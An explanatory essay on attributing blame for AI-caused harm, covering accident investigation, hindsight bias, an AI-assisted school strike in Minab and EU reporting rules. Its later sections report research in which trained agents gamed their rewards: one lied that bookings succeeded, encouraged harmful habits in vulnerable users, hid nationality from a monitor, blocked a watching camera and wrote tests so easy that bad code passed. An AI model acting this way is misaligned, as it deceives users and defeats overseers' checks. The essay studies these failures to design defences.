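*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that learns from experience can save something harmless in one session and misuse it in another. Suppose the career assistant noted that one user was happy after resigning, and later turned that note into a general rule. A log of the harmful conversation would show the rule but not where it came from. Blocking the bad advice would leave the rule in memory, where it could cause another incident.

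### Why accident investigators distrust a single root cause

Failure attribution means identifying one agent and one step as the cause of a failure, but accident investigators in other industries have largely moved away from explaining accidents this way. Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look for causes at four levels. They start with the unsafe act, such as a pilot's mistake, and then look at the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the organisation's decisions.

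The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed a systems approach to safety, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events that starts with a root cause. Any chain can be extended back, so the choice of a first event is arbitrary. Investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar or fixable, or when they run out of information. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that operators get so much of the blame partly because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person. Tracing causes back through a neural network is at least as hard.

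One of Leveson's examples is the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, which killed 159 people. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. When they entered R into the flight computer, it selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it and later hit a mountain. The error can be described as a pilot choosing the wrong beacon or as a database using different names from the chart. The Colombian investigators put the crew's decisions first but listed the mismatch as a contributing factor.

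Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. For each part of the system, including managers and regulators, the investigator asks what it was supposed to prevent, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. In the loan case, the investigator would examine the developer's tests, the bank's sales targets and the rules on lending as well as the assistant's advice. The result is a list of weaknesses to repair, not ranked by blame.

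An investigation that includes everyone takes longer, and a long list of causes can let each organisation blame the others. Developers also need to know what to fix first, and naming the checker in the bridge example is more useful for that than saying the whole team was badly designed.

Aviation deals with this partly by separating prevention from liability. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars the use of the national investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still divide the blame, as a federal jury in Miami did in 2000 when it assigned 75% of the fault for the Cali crash to American Airlines, 17% to the company that supplied the navigation database and 8% to the maker of the flight computer.

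### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers almost always know the outcome, and this affects their judgement in two ways. **Hindsight bias** makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. **Outcome bias** makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if the risk was reasonable.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were told that the British had won gave a British victory a probability of about 57%, compared with about 34% among those who were not told the result.

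Hindsight bias also affects judgments of negligence. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought it should. Among those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A warning about the bias made no significant difference.

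Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 by asking people to judge descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon performed an operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better if the patient lived, even though the surgeon knew the same facts in both cases.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else unchanged. Reviewers rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

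A language model reviewing logs may have a related weakness, since the judge tested by He and colleagues usually attributed the failure to a later step when its input included what happened next.

Outcomes are still evidence about risk. Suppose a reviewer thinks the risk of default after the assistant's advice was either 20% or 60%, and considers both equally likely. The expected risk is 40%. One default makes the 60% figure three times as likely as the 20% figure, which raises the expected risk to 50%. A reviewer who already knows from many cases that the risk is 60% learns nothing about it from another default.

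The obvious safeguard is to judge the conduct before learning the outcome. The reviewer could read the conversations of all 100 users whom the assistant told to quit, without knowing which 60 had defaulted, and decide for each whether the assistant should have asked about debts. This is harder after a famous disaster because every reviewer already knows what happened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission put the total death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

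The US military had used Maven, a targeting system with AI features supplied by the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relates that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) adds ignored warnings. Erfan's headline names only AI, and Leveson criticises this habit of singling out one cause.

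Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That can be true even if the officials are right. A program that correctly processes old data can recommend a school as a target, and people can rely too heavily on a program that works as designed. The disagreement may be about what the software should have done, such as warning its users that an image was years old.

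David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is relevant to who was responsible, but the AI system could still have been a cause. The user also made the final decision in the loan case.

To establish what difference Maven made, investigators would have to work out what the analysts would have done without it. If the analysts had spent hours on the target and compared it with recent images, they might have noticed the school. But if they had worked from the same outdated images, they might have chosen the same target. Investigators would need to know which images and warnings were available, what Maven displayed, how long each person looked at it, and how the staffing cuts had changed the checks.

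Most of that evidence is secret, and even a supplier may not have it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by October the report had been nearly finished for months, but officials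 had been told it would not be released until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

The public account therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials describing a document that nobody outside the government can check. They may be right, but officials also have reasons to stress some causes over others, since blaming the software protects the people who approved the target and blaming old intelligence protects those who bought the software.

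### Duties to report

A legal duty to report incidents can preserve evidence and bring in an outside reviewer. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to national authorities. Serious incidents are those that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

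The Act covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The provider still has to report the incident, even though the doctor's decision comes between the system's error and the harm.

Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link to their system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a fixed time of learning about the incident. The limit is 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report and add to it later. They must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

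Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone it. However, the EU did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers may have little to report under Article 73 until then.

Under separate rules, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its deadlines for a first report match those in Article 73, plus a limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

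The code asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Commenting on its third draft, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not explained how to carry out this analysis or what information to base it on. A provider could therefore stop at the first convenient cause, a practice Leveson warns about, and still call the result a root cause analysis.

None of these rules would have required a report on Minab, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. They probably wouldn't require one on the loan default either. Career advice to a member of the public is not clearly a high-risk use, and one person's unpaid loan is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. Even if it did, the developer could report the default only after learning of it.

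## What agents learn from a flawed credit rule

When a developer builds a mistake about which step to blame into a training signal, it changes how the agent treats every user, whereas an investigator who makes the same mistake is wrong about one case.

Training makes whatever earns credit more common, so a credit rule is also an incentive. Suppose the developer of the career assistant gives it credit when users say, a year later, that they are glad they took its advice. The assistant can earn this credit by giving good advice or by persuading users who have defaulted that money never mattered. Training reinforces both, and the developer sees only that users are satisfied. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

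### Changing the user to suit the system

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how an algorithm can change the data it will later receive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience to one whose clicks are easier to predict.

Rewarding the algorithm only for immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing its future users, does not always work. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. An agent trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and agents trained in the simplest way almost never did. But when the researchers trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst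 performers with copies of the best, cooperation often spread in large groups, because agents that had been cooperating scored higher and were copied.

A company could accidentally do the same if it trains each version of an assistant on immediate ratings but keeps the versions with the highest user retention, because this selects for long-term influence over users. Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely removed the effect in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

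In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose opinion should count when a system can change the user's mind. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, and the system loses 100 points, but the theories turn him into a believer who awards 100 points every time, so influencing him gives the system a net gain from the third step onwards.

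Judging the system by either Bob's starting preferences or his final ones can reward unwanted influence. If the system always follows his starting preferences and he starts as a believer, it is rewarded for pulling him back whenever he begins to doubt. If it follows his final preferences, any influence that works earns credit. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this second rule, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them. They compare eight rules and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system's best choice is often to do nothing. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it would also encourage clickbait, because the system would give less weight to the trust users lose later.

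The ranking of two agents can depend on the preferences used to score them. In a simulation reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an unrestricted recommender scored 7.49 by users' preferences at the time but −0.08 by their initial preferences. A recommender penalized for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively.

### Users who reward bad advice

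Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this concern on language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Other users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the dangers.

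Most real users would not reward advice like that, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users seeking therapy were vulnerable. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

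The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. The users were all simulated, and the researchers had designed some to rate bad behaviour highly. The results therefore show how training on such ratings changes an agent, but not how many real people would give them.

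*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a more ordinary incentive, training two models with 8 billion parameters to win over a simulated audience in sales, elections and social media. Five measures of bad behaviour, such as false claims about a product, rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest rise was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, the same training reduced it from 7.78% to 5.53%. In the sales task, one model's false claims about products rose from 0.91% to 1.43% even though its sales barely improved.

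One of the two training methods gave finer credit by training the model on each audience member's comments about what had worked, as well as on which message won. On average, it increased bad behaviour about as much as the cruder method. Finer credit can still reward a false sentence if that sentence persuaded the customer.

Ratings from real users can also misplace credit. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict ratings therefore scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so flattery gets credit for the help that came before it. The developers did not train directly on the model's predictions and used them only to help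 rank possible responses. In the loan case, a question about savings would probably earn the assistant less credit than confident advice to resign.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

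The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but gives a specific reason only for the use of feedback. It had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company launched the update anyway because users liked it, and later admitted this was the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later and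 began restoring the old version on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May added that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an "early assessment".

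The update may have had the same causal structure as the loan default. If any two of the three changes were enough to produce the flattery, testing each change alone would have revealed nothing, and removing any one from the final model would not have stopped the flattery, so none would pass the but-for test. But OpenAI could repeat the training, unlike the user's year, and train a version with each of the eight combinations of changes to see which ones mattered. Neither account reports such an experiment.

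### Removing credit for changing the user

One response is to stop giving credit for results that an agent achieves by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call the protected part of the world "delicate". It is hard to say what state it should be in, and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are an example. The method scores an action a by the outcome U it would produce if the delicate part Z developed as it would have under a default action ā:

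score(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

In a simple test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so an agent trained on it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, that agent takes the short path.

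The researchers also tried the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. Users' preferences shifted less, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method removes the agent's incentive to change people, but the agent may still change them as a side effect.

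Suppose the career assistant earns credit for users' satisfaction after a year. By their original standards, a user would rate quitting and defaulting 3 out of 10 and staying 5. After months of encouragement from the assistant, the user rates quitting and defaulting 8. Under ordinary credit, advice to quit therefore scores higher than advice to stay, 8 to 5. Under path-specific credit, which uses the user's original standards, it scores lower, 3 to 5.

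Nobody can observe the 3, because the user no longer has the standards behind it. The developer would have to model how the user's standards would have developed without the encouragement, and the paper acknowledges that experiments alone can't generally identify such effects over more than one step. The developer must also decide what to protect. If that includes the user's decision to resign, no advice about resigning can earn credit, since advice works by changing decisions. Carroll and colleagues object that rules like this also rule out helping people improve their preferences, which can be the whole point of a teaching or therapy chatbot.

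### Crediting one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far credit can travel. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two steps together earn a high reward that neither would earn alone. Instead of passing credit back from the final reward, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", scores each action using only two terms:

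score(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

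| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests so easy that bad code passed | Scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Hid the nationality in the wording | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

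The researchers invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone of its description.

MONA's protection works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of letting a fixed model finish the task, the agent started hiding nationality again. For systems far more capable than people, they therefore consider forecasts safer than the feedback on simulated outcomes that RLHS uses. MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, such as by flattering the user in one reply, so it would probably not have prevented the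 ChatGPT episode.

The camera task used an ideal overseer, which real developers do not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. With the best learned approval, the agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. This last agent had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have learned too little to cheat.

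For the career assistant, the overseer could be an experienced careers adviser who reads each reply and predicts its effect. The developer would not have to wait a year, and training would not reward the assistant for slowly changing how users judge success. But the adviser's mistakes would directly affect training. An adviser who underestimated how many users would take the loan could approve the harmful advice, just as evaluators could if a simulator left out the loan. Studying default records would improve the adviser's forecasts, but the more closely approval follows the results of the assistant's own advice, the more MONA resembles ordinary training.

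### Rewarding how the work is done

Process supervision scores each step on how well the agent carries it out. The developer of the career assistant could reward it for asking about savings and debts before discussing resignation, whether or not the user later defaults. This score is available immediately, and neither the slump nor the bank's sales agent can distort it.

The steps have to be judged, and El and Zou note that detailed labels are expensive and rarely available. A language model can supply them more cheaply, but its scores need the same checks as those of the judges discussed earlier. The assistant could also learn to ask about debts but ignore the answer.

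Scoring every step doesn't prevent multi-step hacks if training still adds the scores together. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments also received a reward at each step. Easy tests earned good marks for being correct and also made it easier for the code to earn good marks. Under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the code's marks, so easy tests lost this advantage. A developer could combine the two methods by having the careers adviser approve each question and training the assistant on one step at a time.

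### What restricted credit gives up

The usual objection to MONA is that an overseer will reject good ideas that nobody has had before. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but recognised as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would have found this move, known as move 37, difficult or impossible to learn.

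They reply that Go has a perfect measure of success. Elsewhere, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or could exploit a flaw in the score, and people can't always tell which. An overseer can also approve a plan they couldn't have invented, and the agent can explain its reasoning first. Developers can relax the restriction by letting credit pass back over a few steps. In the camera task, this tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely.

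The reply is convincing where results are hard to check. A computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, so restricting credit for proofs could lose discoveries for little gain in safety. A user's satisfaction with career advice is much weaker evidence of quality than a checked proof, and there can't be many excellent recommendations that no careers adviser would recognise. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust its monitoring.

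A company may still avoid restricted credit for commercial reasons. An agent trained with MONA will usually score lower on the measure that ordinary training maximises, so if the company compares its agents by user ratings, the safer agent may look worse.

### Harms that are hard to trace

If training penalises only the harm that reviewers can trace to an agent, the agent may come to favour harm they can't trace, even without intending to. Suppose users like two kinds of advice equally. Advice A harms 10% of them, and reviewers trace every case to the assistant. Advice B harms 20%, but reviewers trace only 30% of those cases to the assistant because banks and employers are also involved. If each traced case carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty per user is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so training favours B even though it harms twice as many users. Discounting similarly reduces the penalty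 for harm that arrives late, and liability can give companies the same incentive when victims struggle to prove causation.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if the agent tries both kinds of advice during training and reviewers consistently miss the same harms. The experimental evidence is indirect. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant switched from lying to a subtler tactic that seems harder to detect. That fits the argument, although the harm occurred within one short conversation and had an obvious source. They also trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, perhaps because the training was unstable.

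The hidden nationality in the MONA experiments may not be stronger evidence, even though a monitor penalised open mentions of it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the penalty may have had little to do with the hiding.

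Researchers could test whether training favours actions whose harm is hard to trace by giving an agent two actions with the same benefit and the same true harm, but making one action's harm harder to trace. In the meantime, developers can reduce the risk by basing penalties on average effects instead of traced cases. If advice B harms twice as many users as advice A, a long enough randomised trial would show the difference, even if nobody could explain what went wrong for any one user.
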